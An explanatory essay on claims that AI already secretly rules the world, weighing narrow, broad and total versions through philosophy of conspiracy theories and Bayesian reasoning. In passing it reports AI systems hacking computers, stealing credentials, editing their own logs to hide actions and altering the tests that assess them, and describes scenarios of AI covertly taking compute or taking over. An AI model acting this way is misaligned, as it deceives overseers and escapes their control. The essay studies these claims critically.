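# Claims that AI already secretly controls events: unfalsifiability, conspiracy theories and how much to believe

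## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

Hidden AI rule is the claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) pursuing its own aims already steers important events while people believe that humans are in charge. The idea appeared in science fiction long before anyone presented it as fact. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, which began in 1989, artificial intelligences appear to serve humanity but secretly manage it. Since about the mid-2010s, a few writers, broadcasters and forum users have claimed that this is really happening, or at least that nobody can rule it out. They seldom point to an event that an investigator could check, and many explain the lack of proof by saying that an AI clever enough to rule could also hide. Philosophers have studied theories of this kind, known as conspiracy theories, since the 1990s, and probability theory can help assess how much to believe them.

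### Who makes the claim

One much-repeated statement comes from James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator* (1984), a film about a computer system that tries to wipe out humanity. Cameron made it on the podcast *SmartLess* on 19 December 2022, in an interview about a new *Avatar* film. SlashFilm's *Director James Cameron Believes The Events In The Terminator Could Happen In Real Life* quotes Cameron as saying that an AI "could've taken over the world and already be manipulating it", and that people would not know because it would have "control over all of the media and everything". The only argument Cameron gave was to ask "what better explanation for how absurd everything is right now". Will Arnett, one of the hosts, added that a machine smarter than humans would wear down human minds without revealing that it existed.

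The wording changed as other sites repeated it. The version that the blogger Tim Boucher took from entertainment sites ends "Nothing makes better sense to me", which presents the theory as Cameron's considered opinion. In SlashFilm's fuller version, Cameron complains that nothing makes any sense, which is a remark about the times and hardly an endorsement. Both versions include the word "could".

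Benjamin Fulford states as fact that AI has acted on its own in the financial system. Fulford was Asia-Pacific bureau chief of *Forbes* magazine until 2005 and has since written about secret societies and the world's money system. The Sociable's *Down the Rabbit Hole* (2017) collects Fulford's statements from two other websites. In one, Fulford blames the financial crisis on a "rogue A.I." and traces it to computers at the Federal Reserve Board, which heads the US central bank, and at the Bank for International Settlements. In another, dated 1 December 2014, Fulford claims that some bank computers have become sentient, work independently of the central banks' machines and send money to deserving people on behalf of a "planetary consciousness". The Sociable remarks that the two accounts seem to contradict each other. Fulford also wrote that "empirical evidence proves" the account of the crisis,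 but the passages quoted in the article contain no such evidence.

Other people focus on the idea that AI pretends to be less capable than it is. In July 2025 the podcaster Joe Rogan told the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can control a superintelligent machine indefinitely, "If I was an AI, I would hide my abilities." According to Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*, Yampolskiy answered "We would not know" and added that some people think it is already happening. *AI takeover is well underway*, a post on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, presents this as fact. Its author writes that the AI people use every day serves to make them think AI is not capable, that "It played stupid", and that it is now probably too late. The post also claims that AI foments wars and controls the odd behaviour of elites,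 and that vaccines are a means of brain control. There is no evidence for the vaccine claim. The rest of the post lists real things, including a clause on consent in medical research and the Starlink satellites, but nothing in the list shows an AI deciding anything.

### Three versions

Fulford, Cameron and the forum users are making claims of very different size, and an argument that disposes of one may leave another untouched.

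The narrow version is that an AI is acting somewhere without its owners' knowledge and influencing some decisions. Fulford's claim about bank computers is an example if we leave out the planetary consciousness and keep only the software inside some banks that moves money in ways the banks did not approve. That would be a strange discovery, but auditors know how to look for unexplained payments.

In the broad version of the claim, a hidden AI steers major world events but does not control every source of information about itself. A post on a science forum, *How we nkow if A.I singularity, has already happened?* (2020), is a nearly pure example. (The "singularity" is the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control.) The poster asks how anyone knows that a superintelligent AI did not create the pandemic and unrest of 2020, perhaps while carrying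 out an instruction to save the planet. Nothing in the post gives the AI power over hospital records, virus samples or the memories of people who were there, so investigators could look for evidence of it in those places.

The total version removes those places by claiming that a hidden AI steers major world events and also controls everything by which people could find out. Cameron's remark amounts to this if "all of the media and everything" is meant literally. *AI takeover is well underway* extends the control to memory, saying that people who catch on will "quickly forget, become confused or discredited". That is hard to reconcile with the post itself, since its writer caught on, remembered and published.

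The broad and total versions may give the AI the same power over events, but they differ in how much of the evidence it controls, and that difference causes most of the philosophical problems. (The philosopher Juha Räikkä also sorts political conspiracy theories into local, global and total ones, but by the scale of the event they explain.) The narrow version claims the least. An AI that secretly steers wars and elections is almost certainly influencing some decisions in secret, so we should never believe the narrow version less than the other two. The reasoning goes wrong when someone cites evidence for the narrow version, such as a program that hid its activity on a company's servers, and concludes that the total version is true.

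### What the claim is often confused with

People secretly using AI is different from AI secretly controlling events. A government that hides a powerful system and uses it for espionage is pursuing its own aims. *Risk spectrum for undisclosed AGI development and deployment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists six ways in which artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might exist without the public knowing. In five of them, states, companies or private groups own the system. Only one, "rogue emergence", has an AI that hides to avoid shutdown and pursues goals it generated itself. The post puts the likelihood of that case at about 5 percent in the near term, and of a secret corporate system at 35 to 40 percent. These are guesses, and they are odd because the midpoints of the six ranges add up to slightly more than 100 percent. Unless the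 cases overlap, that leaves no room for the possibility that nobody builds a hidden system. The ranking is still sensible, since companies routinely keep secrets.

Other writers blur the line between control by AI and control by people who use it. In *AI: The Ultimate Weapon Is Already Here*, Lane (2026) describes AI as "already in control of the world" in the heading above the main text. Apart from an account of AI agents that broke out of test environments, most of what follows concerns Chinese state surveillance, British police with facial recognition cameras and roadside cameras in the United States. Readers may well object to all of these, but officials chose to use them. The broadcaster David Icke, whose theory The Sociable sets beside Fulford's, also attributes control to humans. He believes that a ruling elite plans to control people by merging them with machines.

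Dependence on algorithms that nobody and nothing directs is also different from hidden AI rule. Social media companies use software to choose what each user sees, and because angry replies hold attention, the software tends to spread anger. SlashFilm cites this effect as the background to Cameron's suspicion. Boucher concludes from it that people have lived under "AI rule" for more than a decade, and mentions the novelist Charles Stross's idea that corporations are slow-moving AIs, which would make the rule centuries old. This has some force as a metaphor, but hidden AI rule requires an agent with its own aims and a secret to keep. A recommendation system has neither, since it can make a country angrier without having any plan for it, and researchers can study its effects.

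An AI malfunction can also be mistaken for a plot by AI. In November 2026 a run of outages hit banks, technology companies and US air traffic control. Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, relayed on television the view of an unnamed person in the industry that AI was behind them. Mullin described software that rewrites its own code and sets off further changes elsewhere. If that had been right, AI would have caused the outages through a fault, without intending to. Sabin (2026), in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, found no public evidence of a coordinated attack, and several of the companies blamed technical problems. Suspected bots wrote roughly 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages. Nobody has established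 who runs those accounts, and the monitoring firm that counted them thinks most of the activity is meant to game the platforms' ranking systems.

Forecasts of a future AI takeover differ from claims that AI is already in control. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Someone who warns of this assumes that it has not happened yet. Earlier in the same podcast, Cameron also made a forecast, saying that AI "could literally be the end of the world". A person can consistently take every such forecast seriously and give hidden AI rule almost no credence.

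### Why the question is no longer only a literary one

In 2014, when Fulford wrote about sentient bank computers, no AI system could plan and carry out a long task on its own, let alone conceal it. By late 2026 several can. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that current systems, "sometimes" without any human having asked, hack other computers, steal credentials, edit their own logs to conceal what they did and alter the tests meant to assess them. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) adds that an AI with its own agenda now looks increasingly plausible to some researchers. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risk, describes how a system might rent or steal computing power elsewhere, so that the people paying the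 bill "just don't know that you're there". His scenario outlines the narrow version as a possibility. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replies that the agents in the reported cases did what their training rewarded, inside test environments with very lax security. The two views are compatible, because an agent that breaks into a server to finish an assigned task has no agenda of its own but has shown some of the skills a hidden agent would need. These developments make the narrow version a practical question for investigators. They lend much less support to the broad version, which needs an AI that can manage wars and economies and has done so without a mistake.

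### Two senses of "conspiracy theory", and whether an AI can conspire

In its neutral sense, a conspiracy theory explains events by the secret action of a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* reports that most philosophers prefer a definition of this kind. By this definition, it is a true conspiracy theory that US President Richard Nixon's associates covered up their part in the Watergate burglary. The definition also covers explanations of surprise parties, which is why some writers add that the plotters must be powerful or must mean harm. The pejorative sense adds that the explanation is badly supported, and this is the sense people mean when they say "that's just a conspiracy theory".

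In the pejorative sense, a conspiracy theory is badly supported by definition, so anyone who calls hidden AI rule a conspiracy theory in that sense is asserting that the evidence is poor and still has to show that it is. Philosophers known as particularists judge each theory on its own evidence, while generalists think that being a conspiracy theory already counts against a theory. Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in such theories, takes a middle position in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (2026). Dow accepts that organisations do coordinate in secret, but thinks the problem is how people hold the belief, above all when they reinterpret contrary evidence as further proof of the plot. Dow's main example is the belief that companies are building AI on purpose to destroy jobs and make citizens dependent on state payments.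 The plotters in that theory are human, as they are in the opposite theory that warnings about rogue AI are a hoax.

One would expect conspiracy theories about AI to name human plotters. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), a commentary by the behavioural scientist Douglas Yeung, argues that AI attracts such theories because its workings are hard to explain and because large companies and governments, which many people already distrust, build and use it. The claim that AI secretly rules makes the AI itself the plotter, and it is not clear that the neutral definition allows this. The philosopher M Dentith requires a group of conspirators, secrecy and a shared goal, and Pete Mandik likewise speaks of "multiple agents". A single AI that does everything alone does not meet this requirement, and neither does a lone assassin who tells nobody about the plan.

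The AI might work with others in several ways, including with copies of itself. Developers routinely run many copies of one model at the same time. Each copy works from its own inputs and does not automatically know what the others are doing, so the copies need to send messages to carry out a joint plan, and somebody may read those messages. ABC News mentions agents at OpenAI that communicated through a public wiki. When copies have to coordinate in this way, it seems right to count them as a group, although one could call them a single agent because they have the same training and dispositions. Exchanging messages would not by itself make them conspirators, because a conspiracy also needs a shared goal that its members hide. Misra attributes the OpenAI agents' communication to training that rewarded it.

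A bank manager who knows what the AI is doing, wants it to succeed and keeps quiet is conspiring with it. People who help unknowingly, such as a cloud company that rents servers to a customer it has never met or a clerk who approves a payment because the paperwork looks right, are not conspirators, because they share neither the goal nor the secret. The same is true of the elites in the DeepLearning.AI post, whose behaviour the AI supposedly controls. The claim that AI secretly controls events is therefore a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense if it involves coordinating copies of the AI or knowing accomplices, and it closely resembles one if a single system acts without either. The difference matters when someone argues that conspirators talk, because a clerk who does not know the secret cannot reveal it, though the clerk's files might.

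### Credence, priors and Bayes' rule

Since the label settles so little, it is more useful to ask how probable each version is. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is as likely as not. A prior is the credence someone has in a claim before considering a given piece of evidence. Disagreements about a claim are often really about its prior. Dentith, for instance, thinks people usually set the prior for conspiracy theories too low because they underestimate how often conspiracies have occurred.

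Evidence comes in through the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves everything where it was. Bayes' rule puts the pieces together, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its credence divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.1 gives odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. The rule is then:

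new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With H for the claim, E for the observation and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true, the same rule reads:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose someone moves into an old house and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it has mice, which is odds of 1 to 9. One morning they find a hole in a bag of rice. Such a hole has a probability of 0.4 if there are mice and 0.05 if there are none, because bags sometimes tear. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, so the new odds are 8 to 9, a credence of 8/17 or about 0.47. The hole is strong evidence, but mice are still slightly less likely than not because the starting odds were low. A creak on the stairs that night barely changes the odds, even if it fits the story, because old houses creak about as often without mice as with them, which makes the likelihood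 ratio about 1.

Cameron's argument from absurdity looks much like the creak. Baffling news is very probable if an AI is manipulating the world, but it is also very probable without one. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and someone who began with a credence of 0.001 would end at about 0.00106. Even 0.95 may be too high, because Cameron did not say what the AI wants, and how absurd the world should look depends on that. An AI that meant to wear people down, as Arnett imagined, might fill the world with nonsense, whereas one that wanted above all to escape notice would have reason to keep the news dull.

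## Whether being unfalsifiable is a fault in a claim about a hidden agent

As long as nobody says what the AI wants, people who believe in hidden AI rule can fit any news to the belief. Many critics therefore call the claim unfalsifiable, meaning that it is compatible with every possible observation, and dismiss it for that reason alone. Believers answer that an agent that hides is bound to be hard to catch. Philosophers have argued over both positions for decades, mostly about human conspirators, and each position is right about some versions of the claim and wrong about others.

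### Popper's demand

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) traces the idea to Vienna in 1919, when his friends admired Karl Marx's theory of history, Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's psychology because these seemed to explain everything. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited "my thousandfold experience" as his justification. Popper then imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save one. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove that they dared to act, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Because the theory explains both men equally well, it gives no idea which of them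 to expect.

Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by an amount that astronomers could calculate. During an eclipse in 1919 they photographed stars near the sun to compare their positions with those in night-time photographs. If the stars had not shifted, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory rules out certain events, and that evidence supports a theory only if the theory could have failed the test. He considered irrefutability a fault, though people often think it is a strength.

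Popper, however, was trying to separate science from pseudoscience, not truth from falsehood. He accepted that a pseudoscience may stumble on the truth, and thought that Freud and Adler had noticed some important things. So if the claim that AI secretly rules is unfalsifiable, that shows at most that it is not a scientific hypothesis. Popper thought that nobody could test psychoanalysis at all, but that Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out wrong. In his view, Marx's followers then made the theory untestable by reinterpreting both it and the evidence until the two agreed.

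### Why any theory can be saved

Popper admitted that followers can always rescue a theory in this way. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already explained why. An experimenter always tests a theory together with side assumptions, known as auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the instrument works, that the sample is pure and that nobody copied down the wrong number. When the result is not what the theory predicts, it follows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. To adapt one of Quine's examples, someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street could walk down it, see none and keep the belief by deciding that they had hallucinated. Philosophers call the general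 point the Duhem–Quine thesis.

If the thesis is right, being able to rescue the claim of hidden AI rule from contrary evidence is not in itself a fault, because physicists can rescue their theories in the same way. In the nineteenth century, the planet Uranus strayed from the orbit that Isaac Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers used the same reasoning to propose another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

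A concealment assumption, that the hidden agent removed or faked the evidence, is also an auxiliary hypothesis. Like the unseen planet, it might be true, but the people who make it need some reason for it besides wanting to keep their theory.

### Keeley's exception for agents that mislead

The philosopher Brian Keeley gave the best-known defence of conspiracy theories against Popper's demand for falsifiability, though he did not set out to defend any particular theory. Keeley (1999) begins *Of Conspiracy Theories* by saying that these are the only theories he knows of whose supporters count evidence against them as evidence in their favour. The more proof the authorities publish for the official account, the more believers suspect that the authorities badly want to be believed. This looks like the habit Popper disliked in Adler.

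Keeley then points out that conspirators, unlike the things natural scientists study, have an interest in the result and try to avoid detection. Neutrinos, for example, are hard to detect simply because they pass through most matter. If there is a conspiracy, investigators should expect forged documents and false trails, so a person who allows for them is not simply inventing an excuse. Richard Nixon and later Oliver North, the White House aide at the centre of a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, used considerable resources to divert investigators, and for a time they succeeded. If the investigators had given up their suspicions as soon as the evidence seemed to contradict them, they might never have uncovered either scandal. Keeley concludes that it is reasonable to demand falsifiability only where we have no reason to believe that powerful agents are steering the investigation away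 from the truth.

This gives believers in hidden AI rule less support than they need. The suspicions about Watergate were hard to confirm at first, but people could test them. In August 1972 reporters traced a cheque meant for Nixon's re-election campaign to the bank account of one of the burglars. If the money had come from a source unconnected with Nixon, the suspicion would have been weaker. Watergate is a good reason to be patient with a theory after early failures, but people can be patient with a theory without making it impossible to test.

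Keeley's exception also applies only where there is some reason to believe that a powerful agent is misleading investigators. There was such a reason in June 1972, after police arrested five men inside the Democratic Party's offices, one of whom worked for Nixon's campaign. There is a comparable reason for the narrow version of hidden AI rule, since AI systems have edited their own logs to conceal what they did. For the broad and total versions, the main reason to think an AI is tampering with evidence about world events is the claim that an AI rules the world, so using that claim to excuse the lack of evidence for it is circular.

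### How much distrust a theory requires

Keeley instead faults bad conspiracy theories for the distrust they require. Most people have never checked that a platypus is a mammal or that gold is an element. They rely on scientists, who rely on one another, and they rely similarly on reporters and official investigators for public affairs. Someone who explains away a report has to distrust the people who produced it, and that distrust tends to spread to other sources.

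Keeley's example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. According to one theory, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms knew about the plot, failed to stop it and hid its failure. At first, only some of the bureau's agents and their superiors had to be lying. When the FBI investigated and reported no cover-up, believers had to include the FBI in it, and then the journalists who must have discovered the truth and kept quiet. Each addition made the theory less believable. Keeley also cites the writer Robert Anton Wilson's argument that a conspiracy that could deceive us about six million deaths in the Holocaust could deceive us about anything, so it is hard to see why Holocaust deniers believe that the Second World War happened. People who keep expanding a conspiracy theory in this way eventually lose their grounds for believing anything, including whatever first made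 them suspicious.

The test has no fixed threshold. Keeley says only that at some point a theory requires more scepticism than "we can stomach", and some people will accept far more scepticism than others. The test also needs adjusting for AI. In a human plot, somebody usually has to lie for each false record, so the number of conspirators grows with the number of records. A capable AI might alter a hospital's files without any doctor knowing, so the plot could grow without adding conspirators. It makes more sense to count the sources that a believer has to distrust, because someone who thinks a hospital's records are false can no longer learn anything from them, whether a doctor or a program falsified them.

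### Vague claims and specific ones

M. Giulia Napolitano, a philosopher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, thinks that Keeley concedes too much. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, proposes that a conspiracy theory is a belief in a conspiracy held in a "self-insulated" way, meaning that the believer uses the conspiracy itself to dismiss any counterevidence that could normally turn up. Two people can believe the same story while only one of them holds it this way. Someone might think that drug companies hide the healing power of acupuncture but begin to doubt it when acupuncture fails to cure their flu. Napolitano would say that this person believes in a conspiracy but does not have a conspiracy theory.

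A belief in a conspiracy C is self-insulated if P(C | E) = P(C) for every piece of counterevidence E that the believer might meet. Napolitano argues that a rational person could hold such a belief only if they were certain of it or if all possible counterevidence were irrelevant to it. If P(C) is 1, no evidence can lower it, but nobody can rationally be certain that a secret plot exists. Evidence is irrelevant if it is exactly as probable with the conspiracy as without it, which means a likelihood ratio of 1. Napolitano argues that the claim would have to be extremely vague for this to be true of all possible counterevidence.

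Napolitano illustrates this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Suppose someone claims only that a group of conspirators arranged the attacks and is hiding the truth. No discovery can count against this claim, since the conspirators could have planted whatever turns up, but the claim also doesn't predict what investigators will find. A more specific claim is that government officials demolished the Twin Towers with nano-thermite, a material that burns hot enough to cut steel. That claim predicts residue at the site, and the lack of enough residue counts against it. A believer who replies that the investigators hid the residue is changing the claim to fit the result. Napolitano adds in a note that a hypothesis with all-powerful conspirators would, like the vague claim, be immune to counter-evidence and predict nothing. The total version of hidden AI rule is very close to such a hypothesis.

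Evidence can count against a claim even if no observation could refute it. Suppose someone claims that a coin lands heads nine times out of ten. Such a coin could produce any series of tosses, so no series strictly refutes the claim, but five tails in a row would still be strong evidence against it. The probability of five tails is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if the claim is true and 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, if the coin is fair, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 3,000. Evidence bears on the claim because the claim makes some results more probable than others. The same could be true of a claim about a hidden AI if it included an account of what the AI wants and what it would therefore let people see.

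Keeley raises the further difficulty that conspirators can read the theories about themselves and change their behaviour, so a true theory might make false predictions. Napolitano accepts this, but thinks that if the conspirators could spoil every prediction, investigators should suspend judgment rather than believe the theory. Conspirators also cannot change what they have already done. An AI that comes under suspicion can be more careful from then on, but a payment it made last year is already in another bank's books, and it would have to control those books too to escape that record.

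Distrust of a source can still be reasonable. Napolitano gives the example of an imaginary believer, Anna, who thinks that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies hide this. (Large studies have found no such link.) If Anna already had separate reasons to distrust scientists, doctors and journalists, it would be reasonable from her point of view to ignore them. It would be irrational for her to trust a source until it contradicted her theory and then decide that the conspirators must have corrupted it. By this standard, an auditor may reasonably doubt an AI system's own logs, since such systems have falsified logs before, but it is irrational for a forum user to decide that an audit is fake because it found nothing.

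### Three senses of "self-sealing"

Critics often express this complaint by calling conspiracy theories "self-sealing". Particularists, who want to judge each theory on its own evidence, reply that the critics slide between three meanings of the word:

- People resist counterevidence to some degree. Scientists do this too, and it is often sensible.
- Somebody could, in principle, defend the theory against any evidence whatever. By the Duhem–Quine thesis this is true of all theories.
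- People in practice refuse to let any evidence count against the theory. This is irrational, but particularists doubt that it describes most people who believe in conspiracies.

Napolitano's evidence that believers behave in the last of these ways is largely the common experience of arguing with someone who won't change their mind. Believers could report the same experience with their opponents. In some experiments, many believers became less confident after seeing good counterevidence. People who suspect a cover-up also sometimes have a reason. In the 1990s Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's crime laboratory, revealed serious misconduct there, which gave people some reason to doubt FBI forensic reports.

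J. C. M. Duetz makes a related complaint in *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, arguing that Napolitano's definition fails by its own standards. On Duetz's reading, the definition describes a fault in certain believers and provides little information about the explanations they believe.

These replies count against the view that people who believe in conspiracies are generally unresponsive to evidence. Napolitano says that only empirical research could settle how many are, so the disagreement on this point is smaller than it looks. The replies do not challenge the argument that complete insulation from evidence is irrational, which particularists accept. They also leave open the possibility that a theory's content insulates it from evidence, even when the person considering it is open-minded.

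### Judging theories one by one or as a class

Generalists, who oppose the particularists, distrust conspiracy theories as a class. According to the programme of the Australasian Association of Philosophy conference (AAP 2026), particularism seems to be the dominant view among philosophers. Hagen (2022), in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, goes further and maintains that generalist arguments in philosophy have failed. Particularists worry that people use the label "conspiracy theory" to dismiss accusations before examining them, and some accusations of conspiracy have been true.

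Generalists usually start from a narrower definition. Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, prefers to define conspiracy theories as theories that oppose what epistemic authorities (the people and institutions best placed to know) claim. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, defends being suspicious of such theories in general, partly because they tend to need implausibly intelligent and powerful conspirators.

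One side counts Watergate as a conspiracy theory and the other does not, so their different verdicts are unsurprising. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism* (2025), call the current dispute merely verbal, since each side is right about the claims it calls conspiracy theories, and then try to revive a substantive disagreement. Boudry and Napolitano, in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism* (2023), would rather drop the distinction, while Dentith and Tsapos, in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism* (2024), want to keep it. Some generalists now recommend only an initial doubt, which evidence can overcome. Speakers at the AAP conference objected that this position is much weaker than it appears. If generalists have to study evidence as soon as someone offers it, they seem to differ from particularists only in starting with a lower prior.

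In *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, Noordhof (2025) takes the middle position that certain features count against any conspiracy theory that has them. This kind of approach suits claims of hidden AI rule. The narrow version deserves an investigation like any other report of unauthorised activity, and calling it a conspiracy theory adds nothing. But we can criticise any claim that a hidden agent controls all the evidence for that feature alone, whether the agent is an AI, a secret society or a demon.

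### Rescues that lead to discoveries

To judge whether a theory is still worth rescuing, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos suggested looking at what the rescues achieve over time. He described scientists as working in research programmes, each with a core that they protect and auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to change. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failed predictions. The search for Neptune was progressive, unlike the search for Vulcan, because astronomers found the planet they had predicted.

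The philosopher Steve Clarke argued in 2002 that conspiracy theories often look like degenerating programmes, and Napolitano is sympathetic to this view. But the Watergate investigation looks progressive by the same standard. Suspicion of a cover-up led investigators to secret payments to the burglars and eventually to White House tapes on which Nixon discussed how to obstruct the FBI.

Critics of Clarke, among them Harris and the philosopher Lee Basham, object that nobody has said how many failures make a programme degenerate. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Lakatos's account of science. Clarke has since argued that any theory can be self-sealing or not, depending on how its supporters treat it. A session at the AAP conference returned to whether appealing to a cover-up differs from changing any other auxiliary hypothesis. One difference is that a scientist who blames a faulty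 thermometer can check the thermometer. People who blame a cover-up can sometimes check too, for instance through a court order to release documents, but only if the conspirators do not control the documents and the court.

By Lakatos's standard, hidden AI rule has a poor record. Benjamin Fulford wrote in 2014 that sentient bank computers were already sending money to deserving people. If so, recipients and auditors should have noticed unexplained payments by now, but no such case has come to public notice. The AI incidents of 2026 do not favour hidden AI rule over the view of researchers who worry about future AI. Believers might count the incidents as a success, saying they had always predicted that AI would hide what it was doing, but those researchers had also predicted deceptive systems, without supposing that one was already in charge. The incidents also became public because people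 noticed what the systems had done, which someone who believed in a perfectly hidden AI would not have expected.

### What each version rules out

The narrow version can be falsified, although refuting it takes a lot of work. It says that an AI is acting somewhere without its owners' knowledge, so an audit that clears one bank leaves every other bank to check. As with many claims that something exists "somewhere", a single case would confirm it, but only a complete search could refute it. But only a limited number of computers can run a capable model, and somebody pays for the electricity they use. Each careful search that finds nothing makes the narrow version a little less probable, and a claim that names a particular system in a particular bank is as testable as the claim about nano-thermite. The narrow version also raises no concern under Keeley's test, because an investigator has to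 distrust some logs, and has independent reason to, but can still trust invoices, electricity meters and other companies' records of network traffic.

The broad version is falsifiable, at least when it names an event, but some people hold it in a way that makes it unfalsifiable. The forum user, for example, asked whether an AI created the pandemic of 2020 to save the planet. Investigators could examine virus samples and records, question witnesses, and look at the result. The world's carbon emissions fell in 2020 but were back near their earlier level a year later, which is a small effect for such a drastic plan. A determined believer could reply that a laboratory's computers altered the data on the samples, that the AI misled the witnesses, or that the plan has barely begun. The last reply makes the claim vaguer. The first two are concealment assumptions, which make the whole story less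 probable and each give the AI control of another source of information. Someone who makes enough of them ends up with the total version, possibly without noticing the change. The forum user had not done this, and it is reasonable to ask how we know if one is prepared to accept an answer.

The total version is unfalsifiable because of what it claims, regardless of its believers' attitude. If an AI controls every means by which people could find out about it, then it has allowed every measurement, news report and memory. Even the discovery of a rogue AI would fit the claim, because the AI really in control might have sacrificed a decoy. The particularists' point that people can defend any theory in this way does not save the total version. Newton's supporters had to propose a new planet and then look for it, whereas supporters of the total version never have to add anything, since concealment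 is already part of the claim. Keeley's exception does not save it either, because it requires an independent reason to think that a powerful agent is misleading us, and on the total version any such reason would have reached us through sources the AI controls. The total version starts from complete distrust, whereas distrust spread gradually in the Oklahoma City case.

This means that believers cannot support the total version with evidence if they do not specify the AI's aims, as James Cameron did not. It does not prove that version false, as Popper would have agreed. If believers adopted Will Arnett's idea that the AI means to wear people down, some observations would be more probable than others, as with the weighted coin, and a long run of quiet, sensible news would count against the claim.

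## What the absence of evidence shows

Most people who believe that an AI secretly controls events assume that its main goal is to stay hidden. Investigators have caught AI systems concealing what they did, but nobody has found one that steers world events. Critics see this lack of evidence as a reason to doubt the claim, while some believers see it as a sign that the AI hides well. Probability theory settles much of this dispute, but the answer depends on what kind of hidden AI the believer has in mind.

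### When silence counts against a claim

Suppose people look for a trace of hidden activity, meaning any lasting effect that an investigator could find, and report none. Write S for this silence, T for the opposite outcome, in which they do report a trace, and H for the claim. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of H after silence = odds of H before × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

The fraction is below 1, and silence lowers the credence, exactly when silence is less probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The claim does not have to make a trace likely. In the old house that might have mice, a hole in the rice bag had a probability of 0.4 with mice and 0.05 without them, so an undamaged bag has a probability of 0.6 with mice and 0.95 without them. The ratio is about 0.63, so an undamaged bag would lower the credence in mice from 10 percent to about 6.6 percent, even though the bag would probably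 survive a night with mice in the house.

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true only if "evidence" means proof. In *Absence of Evidence*, the computer scientist Allen Downey points out that people have explored most of the world's land without finding a unicorn, which is a good reason to think there are none. But absence of evidence can also be very weak evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* that fossils form only rarely, so a gap in the fossil record hardly counts against the theory of evolution, especially when so many other fossils support it.

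How much a lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on how well people have searched. The forum post *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* separates two things that "there is no evidence of Bigfoot" might mean. Explorers may have looked for the animal without finding it, which is evidence against it, or nobody may have looked, which is not. Let s be the chance that somebody searched the right place and r the chance that they would have recognised what was there. If we ignore false alarms, the probability of having no evidence when the claim is true is 1 − sr. With s at 0.1 and r at 0.5, this probability is 0.95, so the lack of evidence barely changes the odds that the claim is true. With both at 0.9, it is 0.19, and the lack of evidence cuts those odds to about a fifth of what they were.

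Much of the current absence of evidence probably counts only weakly against the narrow version of the claim, because most organisations have never searched their servers for an AI acting on its own. But journalists, prosecutors and historians spend years investigating wars, elections and pandemics, and each has something to gain by finding a cause that everyone else has missed. The absence of evidence for an AI behind those events therefore counts more strongly against the claim, unless the AI could keep all of these people from noticing it.

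### Expected evidence has to balance

Believers sometimes go further and treat silence as support for the claim. That is possible, but it comes with an obligation. Before the search, the claim can turn out true in only two ways, together with silence or together with a trace, so:

P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | T) × P(T)

Since P(S) and P(T) add up to 1, the present credence is a weighted average of the two credences possible after the search. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if silence would raise the credence, a trace would have to lower it. Nobody can consistently expect both outcomes to raise it. In the mice example, the bag has a hole with probability 0.085, which would raise the credence to 0.47, and no hole with probability 0.915, which would lower it to 0.066. The weighted average is 0.1, the original credence.

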